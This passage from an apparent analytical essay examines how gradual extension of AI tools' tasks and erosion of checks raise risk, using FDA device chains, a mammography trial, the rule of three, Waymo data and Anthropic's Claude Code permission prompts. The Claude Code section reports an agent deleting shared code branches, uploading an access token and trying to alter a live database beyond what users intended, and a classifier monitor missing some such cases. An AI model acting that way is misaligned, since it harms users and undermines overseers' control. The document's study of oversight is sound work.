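| No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| The latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The first version only | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every version approved so far | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each proposal with the latest version led to a loss of about seven points of sensitivity when the proposals were slowly getting worse. The rule approved about nine updates on average, each of which looked acceptable compared with the one before it. This is the same pattern as in the refunds example, with random variation added.

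The results in the last column are evidence against comparing each update only with the original baseline. That rule let the program lose much of what it had gained, because a version could be much worse than its predecessor and still no worse than the first version. The shop's limit has the same flaw. If the vendor supplied a better model that cut harmful errors from 2 to 0.5 per 10,000, "no more than double the original baseline" would still let the rate rise to 4, eight times the new rate.

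Comparing each step with every approved version did nearly as well as the best rule in both simulations. The shop would compare each step's error rate with both the tool's first error rate and its lowest so far. This also answers much of the sceptics' complaint about outdated baselines, since any improvement in the tool raises the standard for later steps.

When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.753 under the strict rule and 0.771 under the rule that compared proposals only with the latest version, because the strict rule took longer to approve good updates. Feng and colleagues kept the patient population constant in their main simulations. When conditions changed so that an update could be better in one period and worse in the next, even the strict rule approved bad updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms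 in non-stationary settings* (2020), a follow-up on changing conditions, points out that the usual protections against biocreep hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

### Chains of approved medical devices

Under the American 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell a new medical device of moderate risk if the FDA agrees that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have entered the market as the equivalent of a still older device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA has authorized about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them through 510(k).

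*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traces these lines of descent for AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third had a predicate without AI in the first generation. The AI's task often changed from one device to the next, especially in radiology, and the researchers regard these changes as a safety concern.

Newer figures are similar. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. Of these, 159 came through 510(k). About a third of their predicates contained no AI, and the median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a line of devices could pass through four or five generations in a decade. Few predicates served more than one new device, so the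 device used for comparison keeps changing.

Some devices differ greatly from their predicates. *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?*, by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, counts 85 AI devices whose predicate was for a different region of the body. One company won clearance for software that measures ovarian follicles by comparing it with software that outlines the chambers of the heart.

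These chains show that the use of AI can move far from that of the original device, but they don't show that its accuracy fell. The FDA doesn't rely only on a new device's resemblance to an earlier one. In the cases Innolitics describes, it asked manufacturers to show how well the software performed on the new part of the body, though not whether patients did better. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency also opposed letting makers of radiology software skip the review, partly because equivalence doesn't automatically extend to later products.

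*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. That could mean that the devices work well, or that few people would notice a gradual loss of accuracy. To find out, outsiders would have to add up the changes in sensitivity and specificity across every generation in a chain. They rarely can, because the public summaries often leave out these figures. Only 49 of the 168 devices in the 2024 group had a summary that gave both.

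### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Researchers can instead test an AI system against the practice it would replace. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, and these specialists are scarce. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely take over some of their reading.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results of their trial in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The trial therefore removed the second reader's check for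 most women in the AI group and compared that group with one that kept it.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years if there is no next one. The researchers had decided to accept the AI-supported method if they could rule out a rise of 20 percent. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, so the result narrowly met the researchers' condition.

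Sensitivity was 80.5 percent in the AI group against 73.8 percent in the other group, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group against 5.0 in the other, with 44.2 percent less reading for the radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, reports that in an interim check after the first 80,033 women, the AI group's detection rate was already no lower than the other group's.

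MASAI shows how much the choice of comparison matters, because a single radiologist is an easier standard to meet than two. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of more than 250,000 mammograms, sensitivity was 63.7 percent for the first reader alone and 73.9 percent for double reading. If a clinic dropped the second reader to save money and a year later tested AI against the remaining one, an AI system that equalled that reader would pass. Its sensitivity would still be about ten percentage points lower than that of the clinic's original practice.

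The review of ten years of research also covers ScreenTrustCAD, which compared both a small change and a large one with the original standard of two radiologists. The small change was AI plus one radiologist, and the large one was AI alone. Both passed for cancer detection, with ratios of 1.04 and 0.98 respectively. A programme that wanted to move from two radiologists to one and then to none could rely on this trial's direct comparison of AI alone with two radiologists.

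MASAI's result does not show that later reductions in human reading would be safe. If screening programmes made AI-supported reading the new standard and tested the next reduction against it with another 20 percent margin, four such trials could allow interval cancers to double, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. The software has also changed since the trial, which used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 with the newer 2.1. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers the share was about the same, at 44.5 and 45.0 percent. This looks like an improvement over version 1.7, but the comparison no longer includes two radiologists.

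Few organizations could copy this trial. Even with more than 100,000 women, the researchers observed only around 175 interval cancers, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Interval cancers were also about eight times as common as the shop's harmful errors. Medical AI companies seldom run randomized trials. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found some details of a study for 368 cleared devices, and only six of those studies were randomized trials.

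A smaller organization can use the same design with fewer cases. The shop could send a random half of its cases through the original arrangement, in which an employee reads every reply, and compare the two halves on an error common enough to measure, such as replies that need a correction. If 5 percent of replies need one, a few thousand cases in each half would be enough to detect a rise to 7 percent.

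### Records that show which comparison an organization makes

An organization's approval notes usually show what it compares each step with. If the note for the shop's seventh step reads "errors unchanged since last month", the manager compared the step with previous practice. If it gives the error rate at the first approval, the current rate and the expected rate after the step, the manager compared the step with the original baseline. The wording of a limit also shows the reference point. A limit of "no more than 20 percent above the current rate" moves with every step, unlike "no more than 4 per 10,000", which stays the same until somebody changes it.

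Other documents can confirm or contradict what managers say they do. The first approval should still be on file, with its list of tasks and checks and the error rate measured at the time. If it can't be found, managers aren't comparing new steps with it. The date of each comparison figure also matters, because a rate from a quiet season may no longer describe previous practice. A refusal is stronger evidence than any stated policy. If the file shows that a manager turned down a small step because the total had grown too large, the organization was plainly watching the total.

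Missing notes do not prove that the organization drifted, since small firms write little down. A manager can partly rebuild the history from the dates of settings changes, and can repeat the test that preceded the first approval. If the letting agency ran its fifty old repair requests through the tool with its current settings, it would learn whether the tool had got worse at its original task, but nothing about how it handles rent letters, which were not in the original test.

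The first approval includes no error rate for a task added later, so the fair comparison is with the people who did that task before, as in MASAI. The refunds assistant's 2 errors per 10,000 came from drafting replies that an employee read, but by step ten it also pays refunds and refuses claims. If employees working alone used to make 15 harmful errors per 10,000 across all these tasks, an assistant that makes 12.4 is an improvement, however far it has moved from the original baseline. If they used to make 3, the shop has accepted about four times as many errors to save their time. The shop can tell which is true only if it counts employees' errors on each task before handing it over.

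## What a period without incidents shows

Few organizations keep the error counts needed for such comparisons. When a manager proposes giving an AI tool more tasks, the usual argument is that it has run for months without incident. Dekker lists this trust in past success among the causes of drift, while defenders of gradual trust see the same record as a reason to take the next step. A record without incidents is some evidence of reliability, but its strength depends largely on how many cases the tool has handled.

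The study that Alaska Airlines sent to the FAA in 1996 covered five aircraft, none with a history of jackscrew trouble. If 17 aircraft in a fleet of 40 had such a history, a random sample of five would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

### The rule of three

Statisticians use a shortcut for records like this. If a harmful event has not occurred in *n* independent cases, they can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. The reasoning runs backwards from the quiet record. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* cases all pass without harm is

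(1 − *p*)ⁿ

and the higher the rate, the less likely a long quiet run becomes. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

A run of 3,000 cases without an incident supports the claim that harm occurs in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, puts the number needed more precisely at about 2,995. It also proves that a record of zero errors never brings the upper limit on the error rate down to zero. After 3,000 cases without an incident, the true rate could be zero or 1 in 2,000, and the record isn't enough to show which.

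The limit is much looser for a task that makes up a small part of the record. If the letting agency has sent 3,000 letters without trouble and 5 percent of them were about rent, only 150 were rent letters. That record shows only that fewer than about 1 in 50 rent letters are harmful. At 50 rent letters a month, the agency could still be sending almost one harmful letter a month.

The other 2,850 letters are evidence about some faults but not others. A tool that mixes up tenants' names will probably do it in both kinds of letter, so all 3,000 letters are evidence about that fault. Only the rent letters show whether the tool adds up arrears correctly or threatens eviction too early. Evidence from one task therefore carries over to the next only for faults that both tasks share, and the agency starts with no evidence about faults specific to the new task.

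*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) builds a similar condition into a method for deciding which AI answers can be released without review. Experts grade answers from a pilot, and the method picks the rule that automates the most work while keeping errors among the released answers under a set limit. Judging a rule requires grades for the kind of answers it would release, so high grades on questions people already trusted the tool with are not enough.

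Organizations also tend to expand delegation in whichever tasks have gone best, and some tasks go best by luck. Imagine a tool that does ten tasks and causes harm on average once in 300 cases of each. After 300 cases of every task, about four of the ten will have had no incidents by chance alone. A manager who drops the checks on those four is removing them from tasks that are no safer than the other six. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* suggests dividing the accepted chance of a wrong verdict among the tests. With ten tasks, each would then need about 5,300 cases without an incident, instead of 3,000, to support the claim that its rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000.

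### Removing a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten

A period without incidents is even weaker evidence that the next step is safe when that step removes a check. For example, a tool that makes a serious error once in 5,000 cases will make one every ten months on average in an organization that handles 500 cases a month. If a reviewer reads every case and catches nine errors in ten, an error causes harm only about once every 100 months. Without the reviewer, that becomes about once every ten months.

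The table gives the share of organizations in this position that would have seen no harm at all.

| Time since the decision | Kept the reviewer | Removed the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 97% | 74% |
| 6 months | 94% | 55% |
| 12 months | 89% | 30% |
| 30 months | 74% | 5% |

A manager might begin by thinking it equally likely that harm now comes every 10 months on average or still comes every 100. The first three months will probably pass without harm in either case, although the risk is ten times higher in the first. After three months without harm, the manager should raise the probability of the lower risk from 50 percent to about 57 percent.

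Barkett and colleagues call the step from "no disaster" to "safe" a "logically invalid inference". They are right that a quiet period doesn't prove safety, but the seven-point gain makes it weak evidence. Their advice to demand positive evidence of safety for each advance still holds.

It takes 15,000 cases without an incident, or 30 months, to show with 95 percent confidence that the unreviewed tool causes harm less than once in 5,000 cases. It would take 150,000 such cases, or 25 years, to show that harm was still as rare as 1 in 50,000 after the reviewer was removed.

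Hardly any organization waits that long. Suppose 100 organizations remove the reviewer, and each one that sees no harm in the first three months takes another step that doubles the risk again. After six months, about 41 of them would have taken both steps and seen no harm, while running twenty times the original risk.

### Why the arithmetic is too kind to AI tools

All these figures depend on the cases staying alike, the tool staying the same, errors being independent, and somebody noticing the harm. In a December 2025 mailing-list exchange, the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini made part of this explicit for driverless cars. He said the inference from accident-free use assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used" (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). AI tools routinely break that condition.

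Vendors update their models, sometimes without telling customers. If a new version arrives every three months, an organization with 500 cases a month never collects more than 1,500 on any one version. Its upper limit on the incident rate therefore never gets below 1 in 500, however many years the tool has run. Counting only one version's cases may be too strict, since successive versions have much in common and a record on one is some evidence about the next. But nobody can tell how much without testing the new version, and a customer who doesn't know the model has changed won't think to test it.

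The people a tool deals with can also change. The letting agency might take on a block of student flats, where five tenants share a lease and a letter about one person's arrears reaches all of them. None of the 3,000 earlier letters involved a shared lease. Even if the tool works as well as before, its clean record is not evidence about the mistakes it might make with these tenants.

Attackers choose their cases, so their attempts are not a random sample. The rule of three also works in their favour. If a hidden instruction gets past the tool once in 1,000 tries, an attacker who can send 3,000 messages has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

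Test results published by AI developers don't easily fill this gap. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares documents in which developers report a zero or near-zero result. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, and Anthropic's from a count across a set of tasks. If a developer reports "0%" without the number of attempts, readers can't even tell whether it saw exactly zero events.

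Errors can also cluster. If the small company's 3,000 invoices come from 60 suppliers, and whether the tool misreads a date depends on the supplier's layout, the company has run something closer to 60 tests than 3,000. A record without incidents then supports only the claim that the tool misreads fewer than 1 layout in 20. Clustering also makes incident-free periods longer. If the unreviewed tool made its serious errors in batches of ten, at the same average rate of 1 in 5,000, 97 percent of organizations would see none in the first three months, although the average harm would be the same.

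The same problem affects checks. Two checks that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their misses are independent. If a company replaces its clerk with a second model from the same vendor, both models may get the same invoice wrong. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for testing AI systems, requires evidence that controls are independent, such as separate code, data, vendors and causes of failure. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* (2026) avoids assuming independence by measuring the second check only on errors that the first one missed.

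Some harm also goes unreported. Tenants who receive a wrong demand for £40 may pay it without complaint. If only one harmful error in four comes to light, 3,000 cases without a reported incident support the claim that fewer than 1 case in 250 has a harmful error, rather than fewer than 1 in 1,000.

### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

Developers of driverless cars faced this problem early. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three applied to miles instead of cases. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would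 need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report.

A real fleet will eventually kill someone, and showing that it is safe then takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80 percent chance of detecting that cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers would require about 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars some 500 years. Cars only 5 percent safer would need 215 billion miles. The human benchmark also changes, since the American death rate had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would need other evidence, including simulation, focused tests and pilot studies. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the failure-free distance for them was only 3.9 million miles.

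Ten years later, Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is almost exactly the RAND figure. The company says it still cannot compare fatal crashes on their own with statistical confidence, but it can compare more common harms. Average human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes that caused serious injury or death over that distance, while Waymo's cars had about three. For crashes with any reported injury, the numbers are roughly 1,020 for human drivers and 180 for Waymo.

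Waymo reports no crashes with serious injury or death in three cities, which appears as a 100 percent reduction in each. These zeros need to be read alongside the number of miles driven. With that number, the rule of three gives the highest crash rate consistent with each city's record.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes | Highest rate left open, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
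|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record is strong in Los Angeles but only just beats the human rate in Austin. In Atlanta, a clean record is still compatible with cars that are worse than human drivers. Careful readers can see these differences in the confidence intervals Waymo publishes with its percentages, but a headline with "100 percent" in it would hide them.

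Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software releases, as if the system had stayed the same, because splitting them would reduce statistical power. To check whether a new release is safe, the company tests it against set criteria before putting it on the road. The comparison leaves out freeways, where the cars have driven few miles, and the cities it covers get no appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. The results therefore do not necessarily apply to freeways or snowy roads.

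Most of this evidence comes from Waymo itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, did its own count in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers started with the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, for 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, which left 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then judged from each description whether an ordinary driver would have reported the crash to the police, and kept about 22 percent. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles.

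By this count, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The rate was 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo disclosed its driverless mileage. Without the mileage, even an accurate list of crashes can't show whether a car is safe. The abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, limits the results to the vehicles studied and calls its method of reading reports one by one unsustainable as fleets grow.

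Phil Koopman, a car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). An accurate average can still hide a rare situation that the cars handle badly. The same risk applies to a single good percentage for an AI tool that does six different jobs.

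Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic has held up for deaths. For injuries, self-driving cars have driven far enough, and done so much better than people, that the difference can be detected. A letting agency handles too few cases for a similar comparison and usually has no human error rate to compare with.

### Evidence that does not wait for harm

Defenders of gradual trust can reasonably reply that people don't have to judge a tool by its disasters alone. The researchers who studied Waymo's cars drew their conclusions from less serious crashes. Waymo also tested its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The company reported that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

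Errors that a reviewer catches are the easiest evidence to collect. In the example with 500 cases a month, the reviewer catches nine serious errors for each one that gets through, so the first caught error comes after about 11 months on average, compared with 100 months for the first one that gets through. Smaller corrections come even sooner. In Utah's prescription pilot, the state learned more from the reviewing doctors' disagreements with the AI than from three months without a reported serious incident.

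Minor errors are evidence about serious ones only if the two have the same causes. A drop in spelling mistakes would not show that the tool has stopped writing to the wrong tenant. Near misses are also useful as evidence only if someone records them, and people handle many of them informally. According to Barkett and colleagues, operators at Three Mile Island dealt with routine anomalies through workarounds that they did not systematically report, because the organization could not sustain treating each anomaly as a potential crisis.

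Recording near misses isn't enough if people get used to them, as NASA's engineers did with the shuttle's scorched O-rings. A manager can read a caught error as proof that the check works or that the tool fails, and should decide beforehand which reading to use, as the small company did when it tested a higher payment limit. If the reviewer catches four wrong payments in a month, the check has worked, and the case for removing it is weaker.

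The manager can test the check directly by slipping invoices with known faults into the clerk's pile and counting how many the clerk stops. The same arithmetic applies, and *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* gives the formula. If a reviewer catches all of *n* planted errors, the true catch rate is at least 0.05 to the power 1/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Catching 20 out of 20 supports a rate of at least 86 percent, and it takes 29 out of 29 to support the 90 percent assumed in the earlier example. A reviewer who catches 27 out of 30 has scored 90 percent, but that result supports a true rate of only about 76 percent or higher. At 76 percent, harm would get past the reviewer every 42 months instead of every 100.

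Organizations tend to assume how good their human reviewers are instead of measuring it. *READY or Not* (2026) studies how to decide when AI agents are reliable enough to deploy with human review. When its procedure assumed better reviewers, it let the agents handle more cases alone. The results were less reliable and could fail a test on 375 new cases that a more cautious setting passed. Even a perfect score on 375 cases would only show that the error rate was below 0.8 percent.

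*R-BED* proposes measuring how often reviewers reject correct recommendations as well as how often they approve ones known to be wrong, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error and still be useless. It also treats fast, near-total approval as a warning sign. It classes each control as supported, refuted or unresolved. Three months without incidents after a check is removed would count as unresolved, an option most approval forms lack. For one class of system, *R-BED* also asks for monthly retests of the controls and limits authorizations to 90 days, so that old results expire.

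Planted cases can test the tool too. The small company could send itself an invoice with a hidden instruction to change the bank details and see whether the tool follows it. It would be alarming if the tool did, but passing the test is only mildly reassuring, since a real attacker will try other wordings.

Sampled audits, in which someone reads some of the tool's output, catch a smaller share of errors as the volume grows. In an example from *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot*, reviewers can read 600 cases a day and catch 85 percent of the errors in what they read. At 300 cases a day, they read everything and stop 85 percent of all errors. At 1,644 cases a day, the same reviewers, working just as well, stop 31 percent. Most errors now get through, although nobody decided to weaken the check and the tool has no new task.

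Audits are also poor at finding rare faults. If the organization with 500 cases a month reads one in ten, it will find a serious error about once in 100 months. Audits are better at finding common faults, and the auditor can choose which cases to read. Suppose 25 of the agency's 500 monthly letters concern rent. A random tenth of all letters would include about 30 rent letters a year, and if all 30 were fine, the agency could conclude only that fewer than one in ten rent letters is harmful. If an employee instead read every rent letter and no others, and all 300 in the year were fine, the agency could conclude that fewer than 1 in 100 is harmful, with half as much reading.

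## Why the accumulated change goes unnoticed

Tests and audits show how an AI tool performs now. To see that its remit has grown too far, people also need to compare the present with the start, which is easier than detecting each step. The refunds shop could not have detected any one of its ten steps from a month's errors, but a month or two of cases would have revealed the sixfold rise they added up to. Organizations can still miss such a rise. Psychologists have looked for an explanation in how people judge gradual change. Other causes are that people stop using a check that is still in place, managers count the work a tool completes but not its errors, and employees who remember the first approval change jobs.

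### Experiments on gradual worsening

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the experiment closest to Dekker's idea. Gino and Bazerman expected people to judge new behaviour against past behaviour. In their example, an accountant would refuse to certify a client's sudden breach of the law, but might sign if the client had stretched the rules a little further each year.

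To test this, they showed 76 people, mostly students, 16 photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, participants signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true figure. They earned 4 percent of each estimate they approved and nothing for those they rejected. The computer checked one time in ten, and anyone who had approved an estimate outside the 10 percent limit lost $5.

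Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then estimates of about $14. For the other half, the estimate climbed by roughly 40 cents a round until it reached the same $14. In the last six rounds, when both groups judged identical estimates, people who had seen the gradual climb approved 52 percent of them, compared with 24 percent for people who had seen the jump. In the first round at $14, the approval rates were 26 percent and 3 percent, respectively.

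Participants agreed to the same 10 percent limit each time they signed, and the climbing estimates exceeded it from the fourth round on. Some people who saw a sudden jump instead also got used to it, since approval in that group rose from 3 to 37 percent within six rounds.

In a second experiment, 74 participants guessed the amounts themselves after twelve rounds and earned money for accuracy. The average guess was $11.14 after a gradual climb and $10.23 after a jump. In the gradual group, 59 percent had just approved an estimate of about $14, 26 percent above that group's average guess. Even at face value, the experiment shows people tolerating a figure that most of them probably didn't believe, more than failing to notice the change.

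Bazerman no longer stands by these claims. In February 2025 he posted a message on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers record who collected the data for papers they wrote with Gino. He said he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original results. He also recorded that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had access to the raw data. Gino faced accusations of unethical behaviour in 2021, and in 2025 she became the first faculty member in Harvard's history to lose tenure, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). Bazerman gives the failed replication as his reason for losing faith in the paper and does not say that its data were false.

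David Welsh and three colleagues studied people's own cheating in 2015. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of their four experiments, in which 73 college students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. One group could take $2.50 for each correct answer in every round. Another group earned nothing for the first two rounds and $2.50 per correct answer in the third. For the third group, the rate rose from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50. Hidden codes on the worksheets let the researchers identify who had cheated, and the students whose pay rose gradually cheated at double the rate of the others.

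According to the researchers' percentages, quoted by Big Think, half of the gradual group cheated in the first round, for 25 cents a problem, and 60 percent cheated in the last. Only about 30 percent of the students who had earned nothing in the first two rounds cheated in the last one. If these figures come from the same experiment and the three groups were equal in size, the difference in the last round is about seven people. The students also knew they were cheating, whereas a manager who raises a payment limit usually thinks the decision is sensible. The experiment may therefore help explain how people excuse a step to themselves, but it is hardly evidence about whether they notice the accumulated change.

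*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* found the opposite result. In its four experiments, participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had already committed minor forms of it.

If people can widen a category without meaning to, they might also widen what counts as "safe enough." Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to pick out blue dots among purple ones. As the blue dots grew scarce, people started to call some of the purple ones blue. Similarly, people who saw fewer threatening faces came to see neutral ones as threatening. In a third series, which Big Think describes, participants imagined themselves on a board that judges whether research proposals are ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, they began to object to innocuous ones. The effect persisted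 when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist.

This supports the idea that judgments can move without a decision, but it doesn't support drift, because the participants widened what they counted as a problem. A clerk who behaved like them would become stricter over time, querying payments she used to approve as wrong ones became rare.

People who search for rare things often err the other way and report fewer of them. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people identify cancerous blood cells, notes that the direction of the error can depend on whether observers learn after each item if they were right. With such feedback, they tend to become more reluctant to report a rare target, and without it they tend to report more. A clerk gets lopsided feedback, because a supplier complains when she holds up a correct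 payment, but she may never hear about a wrong one she lets through. That could plausibly teach her to approve more, though none of these experiments tested it.

The laboratory evidence therefore doesn't establish that people gradually accept changes they would refuse if made all at once. This may still be true of maintenance intervals and AI tools.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code give firmer evidence about a different cause, which is that people stop using a check that is still in place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the tool's default was "purposefully conservative", and it asked the user to approve every file write and command before carrying it out.

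Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and that people stop paying close attention after approving many in a row. Some users switched the prompts off, and more did so as they gained experience. The company also logged cases in which the agent went further than the user intended. It deleted branches of code on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database.

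In the first half of 2026, Anthropic released auto mode as an alternative. In this mode a classifier, a separate AI model, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocking those it judges risky and allowing the rest. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

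| Stage | What happens by default | Anthropic's advice on auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | A person approves every file write and command | None, since it did not exist |
| Preview, first half of 2026 | The same, unless the user switches auto mode on | Use it in isolated environments |
| From 14 August 2026 | The classifier decides in new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans | Review high-stakes changes to live systems yourself |
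| Late October 2026 | The classifier decides in most Claude apps on those plans | No change announced |

Anthropic's advice loosened along with the default. At launch, it recommended auto mode only for isolated environments, where a mistake can't reach anything important. By August, it was naming companies that used auto mode as standard in production. Anthropic had tested the classifier for several months in between, so it wasn't just relying on an absence of reported problems. But a customer who read only the August advice wouldn't know that it had once been stricter.

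By August, users were approving 97 percent of prompts, so refusals had fallen from 7 in 100 to 3 in 100, although the two figures may cover different users and periods. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex. The rate alone can't show that, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99 percent of prompts if only 1 in 100 was for something the agent shouldn't do. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do push back when a question seems worth their time.

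Another set of figures is clearer evidence that a check is in decline. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Each of these users made a small decision to save time, and probably nobody except Anthropic was tracking the total.

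To measure how well the remaining prompts worked, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

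Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6 percent) and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had blocked. Having a person review every command after the classifier would have raised the total blocked to 943 (89.6 percent), an increase of about half a percentage point.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue fits this decline well, but it can't explain why they missed about 83 percent of the commands before they had time to tire. They may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in other work, or some may not have recognized the command as dangerous. They were also working on somebody else's project, and developers whose own database is at risk might read more closely,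 so the overall block rate of 13.6 percent may be too low for people at work.

The loss of a check in this way is hard to see afterwards. At the organization with 500 cases a month, a reviewer who catches nine errors in ten lets harm through about once every 100 months. If the reviewer grows as inattentive as the testers, harm occurs about every 12 months. If the organization then removes the reviewer, harm occurs every 10 months.

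Compared with previous practice, that last step raised the risk by only about 16 percent. The risk had already risen more than eightfold while the reviewer was still in place and a name still appeared on every approval. Nobody proposed that earlier change, so it has no date or signature. The testers' results can't show that their attention was ever better than it was at the start of the study, but the example shows why an organization that assumes the reviewer's check works can badly misjudge the total increase in risk.

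### Which review the classifier outperformed

Anthropic's August comparison depends on what counts as manual review. The company wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", so it compared the classifier with manual review as people practise it. That review stopped about one dangerous command in seven, so by this standard the new default widened the safety margin a great deal. A critic who calls the new default the end of human oversight is defending that same review.

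The change looks worse when judged against manual review as Anthropic designed it. The prompt was meant to have a person read the command, understand what it would do and refuse it if they didn't want that. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what the user asked for. Anthropic calls this "the honest number" and says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Some of the cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so at least a few people were still reading their prompts.

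Both judgments can be right, because they apply to different users. Making auto mode the default meant stricter checks for people who had let nearly every command run without asking, since auto mode ignores the broadest standing rules. On the same day, it meant weaker checks for people who had read each prompt.

Anthropic measured what people stop when they click through prompts and what its classifier stops, but it gives no figure for what a careful person stops. Without that figure, nobody can measure auto mode against manual review as intended, and people will probably compare later versions with the classifier's 89 percent. A drop to 85 percent would look minor, and it would be hard to say how far either figure is from the check the prompts were supposed to provide.

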